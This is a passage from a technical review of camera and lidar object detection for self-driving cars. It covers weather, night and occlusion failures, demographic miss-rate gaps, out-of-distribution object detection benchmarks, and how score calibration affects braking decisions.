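Weather labels can also be misleading. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) noted in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* that images labelled "rainy" in BDD100K, a large public collection of driving videos, often show only a wet road. For *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two annotators and an arbitrator label the weather in 5,933 street images. The labellers couldn't tell whether it was raining in 1,856 of them.

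### Accuracy in corrupted images, in fog and at night

Michaelis and colleagues altered images with 15 effects, such as noise, blur, fog, frost and snow, each at five strengths. They trained Faster R-CNN only on unaltered images. On the Cityscapes street scenes, its average precision fell from 36.4% on clean images to 12.2% across all the alterations. (They averaged over several overlap limits, which gives lower figures than a single limit of 0.5.) The detector kept a third of its accuracy on Cityscapes, half on COCO and 60% on another collection with simpler images. Cityscapes contains many small objects, most of them distant.

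The loss of accuracy depended on more than how much the pixels changed. Impulse noise reduced accuracy drastically even though it replaces only scattered pixels, perhaps because it disrupts the small neighbourhoods of pixels that convolutional filters work on. Fog and extra brightness alter almost every pixel but leave these local patterns largely intact.

The largest version of Faster R-CNN was more accurate than the smallest, but both lost about 18 percentage points of average precision on COCO. Average precision fell from 41.3% to 23.4% for the largest version and from 36.3% to 18.2% for the smallest.

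Michaelis and colleagues also tested the Cityscapes detector on a version of the dataset with more carefully simulated fog. Average precision was 30.2% in the lightest fog (β = 0.005), 25.1% at β = 0.01 and 18.7% in the densest fog (β = 0.02). The densest fog reduced the detector's accuracy by nearly half.

On real images from BDD100K, a detector trained on clear-weather images had an average precision of 27.8% in clear weather, 27.6% in rain and 23.6% in snow. The rain result is weak evidence about heavy rain, since many of those images show only wet roads. Another detector, trained on daytime images, scored 30.0% by day and 21.5% at night. Some of that difference may arise because the night images are harder for any detector.

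*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) compared detectors trained on different mixes of day and night images by testing them all on night images. Each training set had 40,000 images from BDD100K. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, a YOLOv5 detector trained only on daytime images had an mAP of 31.8%, compared with 45.5% for one trained on equal numbers of day and night images. Xu used one small network design and the same random seed throughout, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

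Average precision doesn't show how many objects a detector misses at the confidence cut-off a car uses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) studied this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a project still in progress, using a YOLOv8 detector trained on everyday photographs. They set the cut-off so that the detector missed 20% of the objects in BDD100K images from clear days. With the same cut-off, it missed 28% to 36% at night.

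Lowering the cut-off brought the night miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. Depending on the condition, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001, so a miss rate of 20% is close to the lowest this detector can reach.

Taylor and colleagues also used DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, 889 of which had usable labels. A single cut-off for all four conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate cut-offs kept the miss rate at about 19% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. The two collections also differ in their scenes and labels, so these results don't prove that fog is easier than night.

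### Hidden legs and distant pedestrians

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The labels mark which of 17 body points, such as the left ankle or the nose, are visible on each pedestrian. With a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average.

The average miss rate for pedestrians was 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden than when the same joint was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and noses. Parked cars often hide the legs of pedestrians behind them.

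These figures do not isolate the effect of covering one joint, because a pedestrian with a hidden ankle often has hidden knees and hips as well. The eyes and nose are also hidden when a person faces away from the camera, and the detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than those seen from the front.

The detectors differed widely. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.7 points for a YOLOv12 detector trained on everyday photographs and by 6.4 points for a version of Cascade R-CNN made for pedestrians. Their miss rates also depended on the cut-off:

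| Confidence cut-off | YOLOv12-S, general training | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | 31.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.0% | 10.8% |

The low rates at a cut-off of 0 leave out the false detections that a car would have to deal with at that setting.

At a cut-off of 0.25, the detectors also missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. This is a problem for driving because people crossing the road usually appear from the side. The detectors missed pedestrians with their legs together, who are often standing still, 6.8 points more often than those with their legs apart or bent.

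All these differences were in the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, so small image size does not explain them. With the example camera from earlier, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall would appear 110 pixels tall at about 15 metres. The study left out pedestrians 60 pixels tall or shorter, so its miss rates would not cover a 1.7-metre person more than about 28 metres from such a camera.

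### Children, women and people with dark skin

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on four collections of street images. They labelled people as adults or children and as men or women from their appearance, and used existing labels for skin tone. They included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. The table gives the average miss rates from the study's 2024 revision:

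| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| People with light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| People with dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The skin-tone figures come from BDD100K alone, so their level is not comparable with the rest of the table.

Across day and night images, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The four detectors built specifically for pedestrians raise the averages. Faster R-CNN missed only 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children. The night figures for children are less certain because the one collection taken entirely at night contains only 68 children.

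Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they appear smaller, and they show that undetected pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. If size were the whole explanation, a detector would miss a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres as often as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres, because both are the same height in the image. Comparing box sizes doesn't test this, and training sets with few children could also make children harder to detect.

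By day, the detectors missed men and women at almost equal rates. At night, all eight missed women more often, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them.

The average difference by skin tone was 0.4 points and not significant, but it averages results that went in opposite directions. All four general-purpose detectors missed people with light skin more often, three of them significantly, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed people with dark skin more often, but not significantly. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), which used one dataset and two detectors and found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. The evidence for a gap is therefore much stronger for children than for skin tone.

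### Other cities and other weeks

The streets a car drives on keep changing, even when the weather doesn't. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with records from test drives. Its main dataset has about 177,000 segments of 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cuts in. One network turned the movements of the car and the traffic around it, along with features of the road, into 64 numbers per segment. A second network then predicted from these numbers where or when each segment was recorded.

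If two sets of drives had the same mix of situations, this second network would be right 50% of the time. It was right 53.3% of the time for different weeks in the same region and 66.5% for different regions in the same week. So at least 2 × (0.665 − 0.5), or 33%, of the situations in one region would have to change to match the mix in the other, compared with about 7% for different weeks. The driving software was the same in every comparison.

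Lu and colleagues traced the weekly differences to test routes with more U-turns, more cut-ins by large vehicles, and temporary road changes that made the car slow down. They could partly correct for these differences by weighting the test results. For example, if U-turns make up 10% of one week's drives and 20% of the next week's, each U-turn from the first week counts double. With this weighting, the rate of uncomfortable driving in one week predicted the rates in two later periods to within 1% of their values.

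The weighting corrects the comparison but doesn't change the detector. The study used recorded movements rather than camera images, so it doesn't show whether the detector became less accurate.

There is less direct evidence on accuracy in new cities. Six of the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested had learned to detect pedestrians from CityPersons, a collection of street scenes recorded mainly in Germany. In the 31 European cities, they missed between 6% and 42% of pedestrians at a cut-off of 0.25. Without figures for the training cities under the same rules, it is unclear whether the misses came from the new places, hidden legs or the detectors themselves. The Boston-to-Singapore test by Beemelmanns and colleagues, described earlier, measured calibration.

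### How much of the loss the remedies recover

The share of lost accuracy that a remedy recovers depends on the reference accuracy. Michaelis and colleagues used accuracy on clean or daytime images as the reference. For Xu's figures, it is the accuracy of the detector trained on equal numbers of day and night images. The last row of the table covers DA-Detect, a 2023 method, and its reference is the upper bound that Taylor and colleagues list in their review.

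| Remedy | Tested on | Precision before | Precision after | Reference | Share of loss recovered | Condition absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted copies of the training images | 15 image alterations | 12.2% | 17.2% | 36.4% | 21% | Yes |
| Painted copies | Densest simulated fog | 18.7% | 26.2% | 36.4% | 42% | Yes |
| Painted copies | Real snow | 23.6% | 24.2% | 27.8% | 14% | Yes |
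| Painted copies | Real night | 21.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Day images converted to night | Real night | 31.8% | 37.9% | 45.5% | 45% | No |
| 5,000 labelled night images | Real night | 31.8% | 41.9% | 45.5% | 74% | No |
| DA-Detect | Simulated fog | 23.4% | 42.3% | 45.6% | 85% | No |

The painted copies keep each scene's content but replace its textures with those of a randomly chosen painting. Michaelis and colleagues trained on the originals and the copies together, so that the detector would rely more on shape. Average precision on clean Cityscapes images barely changed, going from 36.4% to 36.3%, whereas training on the painted copies alone lowered it to 28.5%. Adding the copies helped in every test, but much more in simulated fog than in real snow or at night.

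More varied real data worked better for night driving. In Xu's experiment, replacing 5,000 of the 40,000 daytime images with night images raised mAP by 10.1 points, and replacing another 15,000 added only 3.6. The first few thousand images from a new condition therefore improve detection far more than later ones, but the developer has to know which condition is missing to collect them.

Xu also used CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert day images to night and back. Two more networks are trained to distinguish converted images from real ones, and the conversion improves until this is difficult. The objects stay in place, so the boxes drawn on the day image still fit. Training on the converted images recovered 45% of the loss without any boxes drawn on night images, but CycleGAN had learned from 4,386 real night images. When half the training set was already real night images,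 adding converted ones raised mAP by only 0.2 points. Some converted images had flaws, such as green noise in the sky.

Adding simulated weather to the training images has helped networks detect objects in real fog, though the tests are small. Taylor and colleagues list a 2018 study in which further training on simulated fog raised average precision for cars from 30.5% to 35.3% on a test set of 33 real images.

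DA-Detect is trained on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones to compute similar features for both. Its high score was on the same kind of simulated fog it had trained on. In their comparison of this method on real fog from DAWN, Taylor and colleagues list average precisions of 20.4% and 21.4%, a difference of only about one point. A large gain on simulated fog is therefore weak evidence of a gain on a real foggy road.

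Other methods adapt while the car is driving. Image-Adaptive YOLO, a 2022 detector in the same review, chooses defogging, colour and sharpening settings for each image. Its mAP on a set of real hazy photographs was 37.1%, compared with 28.8% for the baseline. An ordinary detector trained on the same data reached 30.8%, so most of the gain came from the filters. A network could also update its weights on the road, but it has no labels there and may reinforce its mistakes.

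Changing the confidence cut-off with the weather is simpler, but a lower cut-off only exchanges missed objects for false detections. Taylor and colleagues fixed how many false detections one avoided miss was worth and used this to weight the errors. Separate cut-offs for each kind of weather gave a weighted total 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single cut-off, so they brought practically no benefit. The car would also have to recognise the weather, and the camera-based methods the researchers tried could not reliably identify fog.

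Added sensors can help most in conditions that impair the camera but not the added sensor, as with lidar in the dark or radar in fog. The network that combines the sensors also has to learn when to rely on each one. If it trains only on clear days, when the camera is dependable, it may keep relying on the camera at night. None of these experiments compares a detector with and without an added sensor on the same night or fog scenes, so they don't show how much of the lost performance a second sensor would recover.

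## Tests with objects that belong to no training class

Objects that belong to none of a detector's training classes are called out-of-distribution. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a detector that has learned only cars and pedestrians. Darkness and fog make familiar objects hard to recognise, but even perfect weather would not help this detector classify the sheep correctly, because it has no class for them.

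### Three outcomes

The detector can give a sheep a known label, such as "pedestrian", with high confidence, or treat it as background and report nothing. With the additions described below, it can also report an obstacle of unknown kind, which is what the car needs.

A detector that gives a sheep the wrong label still draws a box in roughly the right place, so the car may brake for the sheep even if it predicts the wrong movements. If the detector treats the sheep as background, it doesn't report an object at all. Ordinary training encourages this error because it teaches a detector to find its own classes and ignore everything else, as Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025). If a sheep stood beside the road in a training image and nobody drew a box around it, training treated it as background.

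This outcome is also the hardest to catch, because most methods for flagging unknown objects check only the boxes that the detector outputs. Suppose there are 100 unknown objects, the detector puts boxes around 40 of them, and a method correctly flags 30 of those boxes. Its success rate on boxes is 75%, but it has flagged only 30 of the 100 objects. Of the rest, 10 have wrong labels and 60 have no box. A lower confidence cut-off would give the method more boxes to check, but it would also produce more false detections.

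*Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) proposes a results table with separate rows and columns for background, unknown object and known class.

### How software flags a box as unknown

A typical method computes a score for each box and compares it with a threshold, which engineers usually set so that 95% of boxes around familiar objects pass. Any box that fails counts as unknown.

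The baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel, described earlier, scores each object by its highest softmax probability. The energy score uses the overall level of the logits. Both methods fail if an unknown object produces one high logit. For example, a sheep with logits of 6, 1 and 0 gets a softmax score of 0.99 and an energy score of 6.01, which is higher than the pedestrian's 4.17 in the earlier example.

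Other methods measure how far a box's feature vector lies from those of the training objects. The nearest-neighbour search described earlier stores all those vectors, while the Mahalanobis distance requires only the average vector of each class and the spread around it. Suppose pedestrian vectors have two numbers that vary independently, with averages of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A box with the vector (7, 2) is 2 standard deviations from the average. A box with the vector (5, 2.5) is 5 standard deviations away, even though its numbers differ less from the average, because the second number hardly varies among pedestrians. The software computes this distance for every class and flags the box if even the smallest distance is too large.

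*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains the detector on artificial outliers. It stores recent feature vectors for each class and models each class as a normal distribution, with its own average and a spread shared by all classes. It then draws random vectors from each distribution and keeps only very unlikely ones, which lie near the edge. These vectors do not come from images, so nobody has to collect pictures of unknown objects.

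The detector's last layer turns each artificial vector into logits and an energy score. A small extra network learns to tell these scores from those of real objects, and its error is added to the detector's loss. On the road, the software compares the extra network's output with the threshold. The method works best if the vectors of real unknown objects also fall outside the clouds. If a sheep's vector fell inside the pedestrian cloud, the detector would still accept the sheep as a pedestrian.

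Du and colleagues compared these methods using Faster R-CNN, trained on driving images from BDD100K. They took the unknown objects from two collections of everyday photographs. The table shows the share of boxes in these photographs that were accepted as known objects when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the boxes in driving images.

| Number compared with the threshold | COCO photographs | OpenImages photographs |
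|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Energy score | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| VOS | 44.3% | 35.5% |

VOS did not reduce accuracy on the known classes, with an mAP of 31.3% compared with 31.2% for the ordinary detector. It did only slightly better than CSI, the best earlier method in the comparison, which accepted 47.1% and 37.1% of the boxes. The results also depended heavily on the detector. With a detector trained on everyday photographs, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 96% of the unknown boxes, which makes it almost useless for that detector.

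### From an error rate to alarms per hour

The measure in the table is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Lidar studies use the same name for the reverse measure. These studies set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points, then report the share of known points that are wrongly flagged.

Two other measures do not require a fixed threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known one, so random scores give 50% on average. Average precision is calculated as for any other class, with "unknown" as the class to find.

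A detector that reports 20 boxes per frame at 10 frames a second produces 720,000 boxes an hour. A threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes would give 36,000 false alarms an hour, and VOS would still accept more than a third of the unknown boxes. In a lidar test from October 2026, described below, the best false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 32.7% of points. The same rate for boxes would give about 235,000 false alarms an hour.

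A tracker can remove many false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before reacting. With a 5% error rate and independent frames, five false alarms in a row would start about once every four or five hours. But frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same view, so a shopping trolley that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next four.

### Known objects in the "unknown" photographs

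Du and colleagues checked by hand to make sure that their photographs of unknown objects contained no known classes, but Montoya and colleagues found people and parts of people in them. If a detector trained on people finds one of these people, the test counts the correct detection as an error. Some of the photographs also showed a dining table with labels only for the spoons, glasses and food on it, which creates the same problem for a detector trained on dining tables.

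The test also ignored objects without a box. The driving detector drew no boxes in 45% of the COCO photographs and 59% of the OpenImages ones, and VOS training reduced these shares only to 40% and 54%. The leftover known objects make the methods look worse than they are, while the missing boxes make them look better, so shifting all the published scores in one direction would not correct them.

Montoya and colleagues removed the known classes, first by label and then by looking through the remaining images. They added new images and sorted some of the unknown objects by their similarity to the training classes. A zebra counts as near for a detector trained on horses. The everyday photographs are the farthest from the driving images. They then measured how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found, using Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR.

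The methods found about 14% of the near objects. They found about 9% of the farthest objects when they used features alone, and about 3% when they used the detector's logits, with or without features. The detector drew no box around most unknown objects. It drew boxes around near objects more often, but it also more often assigned them to a known class. These figures depend on the confidence cut-off and on the dataset's labels being complete, because flagging an unlabelled unknown object counts as an error.

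Oksuz and colleagues avoid the problem of unlabelled objects by judging whole images in the joint test described earlier. They argue that background can't be clearly distinguished from an unknown object unless people have labelled every pixel of the training images. Their results for near and far objects seem to contradict those of Montoya and colleagues. The uncertainty of a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs had an AUROC of 83.7% for images with similar content and 99.8% for pictures of house numbers. For a driving detector, the AUROC was 95.2% and 98.8%.

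The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A detector produces few confident boxes on an image of house numbers, so the image as a whole is easy to reject. For the same reason, the detector is unlikely to put a box around a single very strange object in an ordinary street.

Tests of image classifiers have had similar flaws. *In or Out?* (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the most common "unknown" collections for the ImageNet classes. In two of them, Places and Species, more than half the images showed a known class, compared with 2.5% in the cleanest collection. Carefully selected images can still be hard to handle. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that human experts could assign to a specific class outside ImageNet's list. No combination of classifier and method had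 an FPR95 below 51%.

### Lost cargo and rare objects in camera images

Between 2011 and 2014, road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States, according to figures that Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) cite in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. Everyday photographs are a poor substitute for images of unknown objects on a road, so several test sets show such objects in street scenes.

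Many of these tests cover segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel or lidar point instead of drawing boxes. If every pixel gets an anomaly score, an object is checked even when a network would have drawn no box around it, though its score can still be low. Lost and Found has 1,068 test images of small objects that researchers placed on five streets. Fishyscapes reuses 275 of these images and adds 1,000 street scenes with inserted objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan has 100 test photographs from the web and 382 images of obstacles placed on roads.

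Some methods have scored fairly high on road photographs. Galesso and colleagues, for example, reported an average precision of 79.5% using vectors from a transformer. But a large animal in the middle of a photograph covers thousands of pixels, and a high average precision is much easier to reach when unknown pixels are common.

CODA is a dataset of rare objects found in existing recordings of real drives. Its original version has 1,500 scenes with boxes around 5,937 objects, most of them from the Chinese driving dataset ONCE. Nekrasov and colleagues object that some of these objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also occur in training data. A detector trained on labelled cones then gets credit for finding an unknown object, while one trained on images with unlabelled cones learns to treat them as background.

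### Lidar tests from 2025 and 2026

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 drives past unusual objects with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. In two drives on public roads, they came across the objects by chance, including a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, they placed objects such as a chair, a computer monitor and a surfboard on quiet roads. They chose objects that did not appear in the training data. The test covers points up to 50 metres away and includes individual objects only if the lidar hit them at least five times.

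One study tested methods from camera research on Mask4Former-3D, a lidar network. The network labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty. It often labelled large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles, perhaps because they appeared in places where road users usually appeared in its training data.

An ensemble of three networks had the best average precision, 5.2%. It found 17% of the objects, counting an object as found only if the flagged points overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. The published scores imply that it reported about 12 false objects for each correct one. A method that used the highest logit as its score found 26% of the objects, but reported about 89 false objects for each correct one.

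*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) improved on these results with a network called LIDO. During training, LIDO computes an average feature vector for each class and moves the feature vectors of that class's points towards it. A second branch makes the vectors of known points long. A point gets a high anomaly score if the direction of its feature vector matches no class average, its class probabilities are spread out, or its vector in the second branch is short.

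The table shows the best published scores for five lidar tests. For the three whose names end in "OoD", Mosco and colleagues inserted computer models of objects into existing lidar scans. The scores for these three are for the versions with at most one inserted object per scan. A dash means the launch score is also the latest one.

| Test set | Test scans | Average precision at launch | Later best | False-alarm rate at 95% detection at launch | Later best |
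|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STU (2025) | 8,022 | 5.2% | 15.0% | 58.1% | 34.3% |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD (2026) | 4,071 | 10.6% | – | 27.7% | – |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD (2026) | 500 | 4.0% | – | 45.1% | – |
| nuScenes-OoD (2026) | 6,019 | 18.3% | – | 34.6% | – |
| DriveOSS (2026) | 3,759 | 12.6% | – | 32.7% | – |

Scores on STU have improved greatly but remain low. An STU scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to unknown objects. If 50 points are unknown, a method that catches 95% of them at a false-alarm rate of 34.3% also flags about 720 known points for each unknown point it catches.

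On nuScenes-OoD, which has only 32 lidar beams, LIDO did worse than the ensemble, with an average precision of 6.8% compared with 18.3%. Its accuracy on the known classes was 60.6%, compared with 72.8% for an ordinary network, so learning to flag unknown objects can make a network worse at recognising known ones.

DriveOSS, by Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), adds night, rain and snow. It has 12,661 frames from six cameras and a 128-beam lidar, with separate routes for training and for unknown objects. The network with the highest average precision, 12.6%, had a false-alarm rate of 100% at 95% detection. It ranked some unknown points near the top but others at the very bottom, so it had to flag every point to catch 95% of the unknown ones. LIDO had the lowest false-alarm rate, 32.7%, but its average precision was only 4.4%.

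Yan and colleagues then tested the known and unknown classes together. They chose a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown points in separate validation scenes and applied it to the test scenes. LIDO's IoU for unknown objects was 1.07%, the highest of any method. If LIDO also caught most of the unknown points in the test scenes, it wrongly flagged about 92 points for each one it flagged correctly. Its average IoU for the known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because, with this threshold, it also labelled many known points as unknown.

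Adding cameras improved recognition of known classes in familiar scenes for both pairs of networks that Yan and colleagues compared, by 2.1 and 13.5 percentage points, but it did not reliably improve detection of unknown points. In the pair with the larger gain, the AUROC for unknown points fell with all five anomaly scores.

Some of the unknown objects in DriveOSS, such as small rubbish bins and advertising signs, may not have been entirely new to the networks. Yan and colleagues also trained on SemanticKITTI, which contains such objects in a miscellaneous category that the training ignores. Nekrasov and colleagues had deliberately avoided this overlap.

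Three of the six networks that Yan and colleagues timed can process 10 frames a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per frame. On a powerful desktop graphics card, LIDO took 68 milliseconds per DriveOSS frame, and the slowest network, which combined lidar and cameras, took 180. Computing an anomaly score from a network's existing output added at most 0.25 milliseconds. In Mosco and colleagues' tests, the ensemble took 861 milliseconds when its three networks ran one after another and 287 when they ran in parallel. At 50 km/h, a car covers 12 metres in 861 milliseconds.

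### Occupied space and lidar geometry

A car can avoid an obstacle without classifying it if it can detect which space is occupied. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cells, called voxels, and estimates whether each one contains something solid. Lidar measurements can supply the correct answers for training, so nobody has to label objects by class. Zhou's Foundation4D, described earlier, produces an occupancy map along with its boxes.

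Voxel size limits what the map can show. An area of 80 by 80 metres, 6.4 metres high, contains 640,000 voxels with 40-centimetre sides. A box with 20-centimetre sides fills at most an eighth of one voxel. Halving the sides of the voxels would represent the box better but require 5.1 million of them. The network also learns from examples, so it can mistake an unfamiliar flat object for part of the road. Yan and colleagues plan to extend DriveOSS to occupancy, with labels for free space, known classes and unknown objects.

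Lidar can also reveal obstacles by geometry alone. The software fits a surface to the road, removes the points close to it and groups the rest into objects. This method needs no training classes, but it depends on how well the surface fits. If the estimated slope is wrong by half a percent, the surface is 25 centimetres too high or too low at 50 metres. The software then removes a 20-centimetre box along with the road if the surface is too high, or can report the road itself as an obstacle if the surface is too low.

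Small objects are harder to find at a distance. Lidar beams 0.35 degrees apart are about 30 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so at most one hits a 20-centimetre box. Nekrasov and colleagues write that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings, give noisy results and miss many smaller objects.

### Detectors that accept any word

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed class list with words that the user supplies. One network turns each image region into a vector, and another turns a word or phrase into a vector of the same length. Training on images with descriptions brings the vectors of matching regions and words close together. At run time, an engineer can enter "mattress" or "sheep", and the detector reports regions whose vectors are similar enough to the word's vector.

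This helps with objects that someone has thought of but not collected training images for. Someone must still list the objects to detect, and the list will leave out any that nobody expects. A general phrase such as "obstacle on the road" covers more, but the detector must then match many different shapes to one vector. The detector also still needs a threshold, which involves a trade-off between missed and false detections.

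*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) illustrates this trade-off with pairs of images, an original showing a named part of an object and an edited copy with that part removed. The set is small, and its images do not come from driving. At its default threshold, the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 was right for 47% of the original images and 84% of the edited ones. A lower threshold raised its accuracy on the originals to 81% but reduced its accuracy on the edited images to 42%, so it reported the removed part as present in more than half of them. Another detector, YOLOE, was right for only 8% of the original images at its default threshold, probably because nobody had tuned that threshold for this model.

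The words' vectors can be computed before the drive, so a longer list adds little computation during it. Vision-language models that answer questions about an image in sentences are slower, because they produce their answers piece by piece. If each piece took 20 milliseconds, a ten-piece answer would take 0.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.8 metres in that time. Such a model could describe a strange object in more detail, but a faster system would have to start the braking.

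### What the car loses without a class

A car can use an object's class to predict how the object will move. Suppose an object is at the kerb, two metres from the car's path. A mattress would stay where it is, but a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could reach the path in 1.3 seconds, and a child running at 4 metres per second could reach it in half a second.

If the planner assumes that every unknown object can run like a child, the car will slow down for rubbish bags, but if it assumes that unknown objects stay still, the car will pass a dog too fast. Engineers have to choose a rule, as Uber's did for objects in the class "other". The car also uses the class to decide whether it has to avoid the object at all. It is safer to drive over a plastic bag than to brake hard in front of a truck, but this isn't true of a concrete block.

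The tracker can supply part of the missing information by measuring how an object moves, but motion can't distinguish a dog sitting at the kerb from a rubbish bag next to it, because neither is moving.

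## Calculations and simulations of how a wrong score changes braking and planning

### The braking threshold

Suppose a detector reports a shape in the road that is a person with probability p. If the car brakes and nobody is there, it incurs a cost F for needless braking, such as a jolt for the passengers or a risk from the truck behind. If it drives on and somebody is there, it incurs a cost M for the miss. On average, braking costs (1 − p)F and driving on costs pM, so braking is cheaper when

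p > F / (F + M)

If M, the harm of hitting a person, is 19 times F, the harm of braking needlessly, the car should brake when the probability that a shape is a person exceeds 1/20, or 0.05. It should therefore brake for a shape that is 6% likely to be a person and 94% likely to be something else. The ratio of 19 is only an illustration. A death is far more than 19 times as bad as a jolt, but a hard stop can also cause a crash, and a real car can slow down gently before it has to choose.

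A wrong score can make the car drive on when it should brake, or brake when it should drive on. If the detector outputs 0.03 and the true probability is 0.12, the car drives on, with an average loss of 0.12 × 19 = 2.28 in units of F. Braking would have reduced the average loss to 0.88. If the detector outputs 0.20 and the true probability is 0.02, the car brakes, with an average loss of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for driving on. Drivers have complained to NHTSA about Teslas braking unexpectedly, and wrong scores are one possible explanation.

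An error in the score affects braking only if it moves the score across the threshold. The loss from the wrong decision is then the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by F + M. It is 0.07 × 20 = 1.40 in the first case and 0.03 × 20 = 0.60 in the second. A score of 0.9 that should be 0.7 causes no loss, because the car brakes either way. Yet that error of 0.20 counts more than twice as much in D-ECE as the error of 0.09 that made the car drive on towards a possible pedestrian.

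Taylor and colleagues use the same rule to decide which boxes a detector should keep. They keep a box if its probability of containing a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ = M/F is the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. They trained a model on 21,831 labelled driving images to compute this probability from the detector's outputs. On new images from the same collection, its average calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. With λ = 10 the threshold is 9.1%, but in real fog about 17% of the boxes near that threshold contained real objects. On average, dropping one of these boxes is as bad as 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 false alarms, about twice the 0.83 expected from keeping it.

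### When calibration changes no decision

Suppose a detector's scores are too low, but a higher score always means a higher true probability. An object scored at 0.0125, for example, has a true probability of 0.05. An engineer can correct the scores and have the car brake above 0.05, or leave them alone and have it brake above 0.0125. The same detections exceed the threshold either way, so the car behaves identically. This holds whenever one correction is applied to all the scores and preserves their order, if the engineer adjusts the threshold to match. A team that finds its threshold by trial on test drives therefore gains nothing from calibrating the scores this way first.

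Calibration does matter if the team calculates the braking threshold from M and F. A collision at higher speed does more harm, so M might be 19 times F on one road and 99 times F on a faster one, which gives thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01. If the scores are calibrated, the team can use these thresholds directly. Otherwise it has to find each one by trial, and it may not have enough data to do this for rare situations.

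The error in a score can also vary with conditions. Suppose objects given a pedestrian probability of 0.04 are pedestrians 4% of the time by day and 12% of the time at night. If the threshold for braking is just above 0.04, the car drives on towards possible pedestrians at night, and if it is just below, the car brakes needlessly by day. The same problem arises if scores are too high for cyclists and too low for pedestrians. The correction therefore has to depend on the lighting or the class as well as the score. The class-wise corrections in the benchmark studies do this for class.

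Calibrated probabilities also let the software estimate, without labels, how many of its detections are false alarms. Three boxes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 include 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8 false alarms on average. Taylor and colleagues include this estimate in their method.

### Combining two sensors

Sensor fusion multiplies the evidence from each sensor, so errors in that evidence compound. Suppose a camera and a lidar, starting from even odds, each give a probability of 0.9 that an object is a pedestrian, or odds of 9 to 1. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 0.99. But if each sensor's 0.9 should be 0.7, the combined odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.84. The fused score implies an error in about one of every 80 such cases, but the actual rate is about one in six.

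Both 0.99 and 0.84 are far above a braking threshold of 0.05, so the car would brake in either case. Low scores combine in the same way. Two sensors that each report 0.1 give combined odds of 1 to 81, a probability of 0.01, and the car drives on. If the correct score for each sensor is 0.3, the combined probability is 0.16 and the car should brake.

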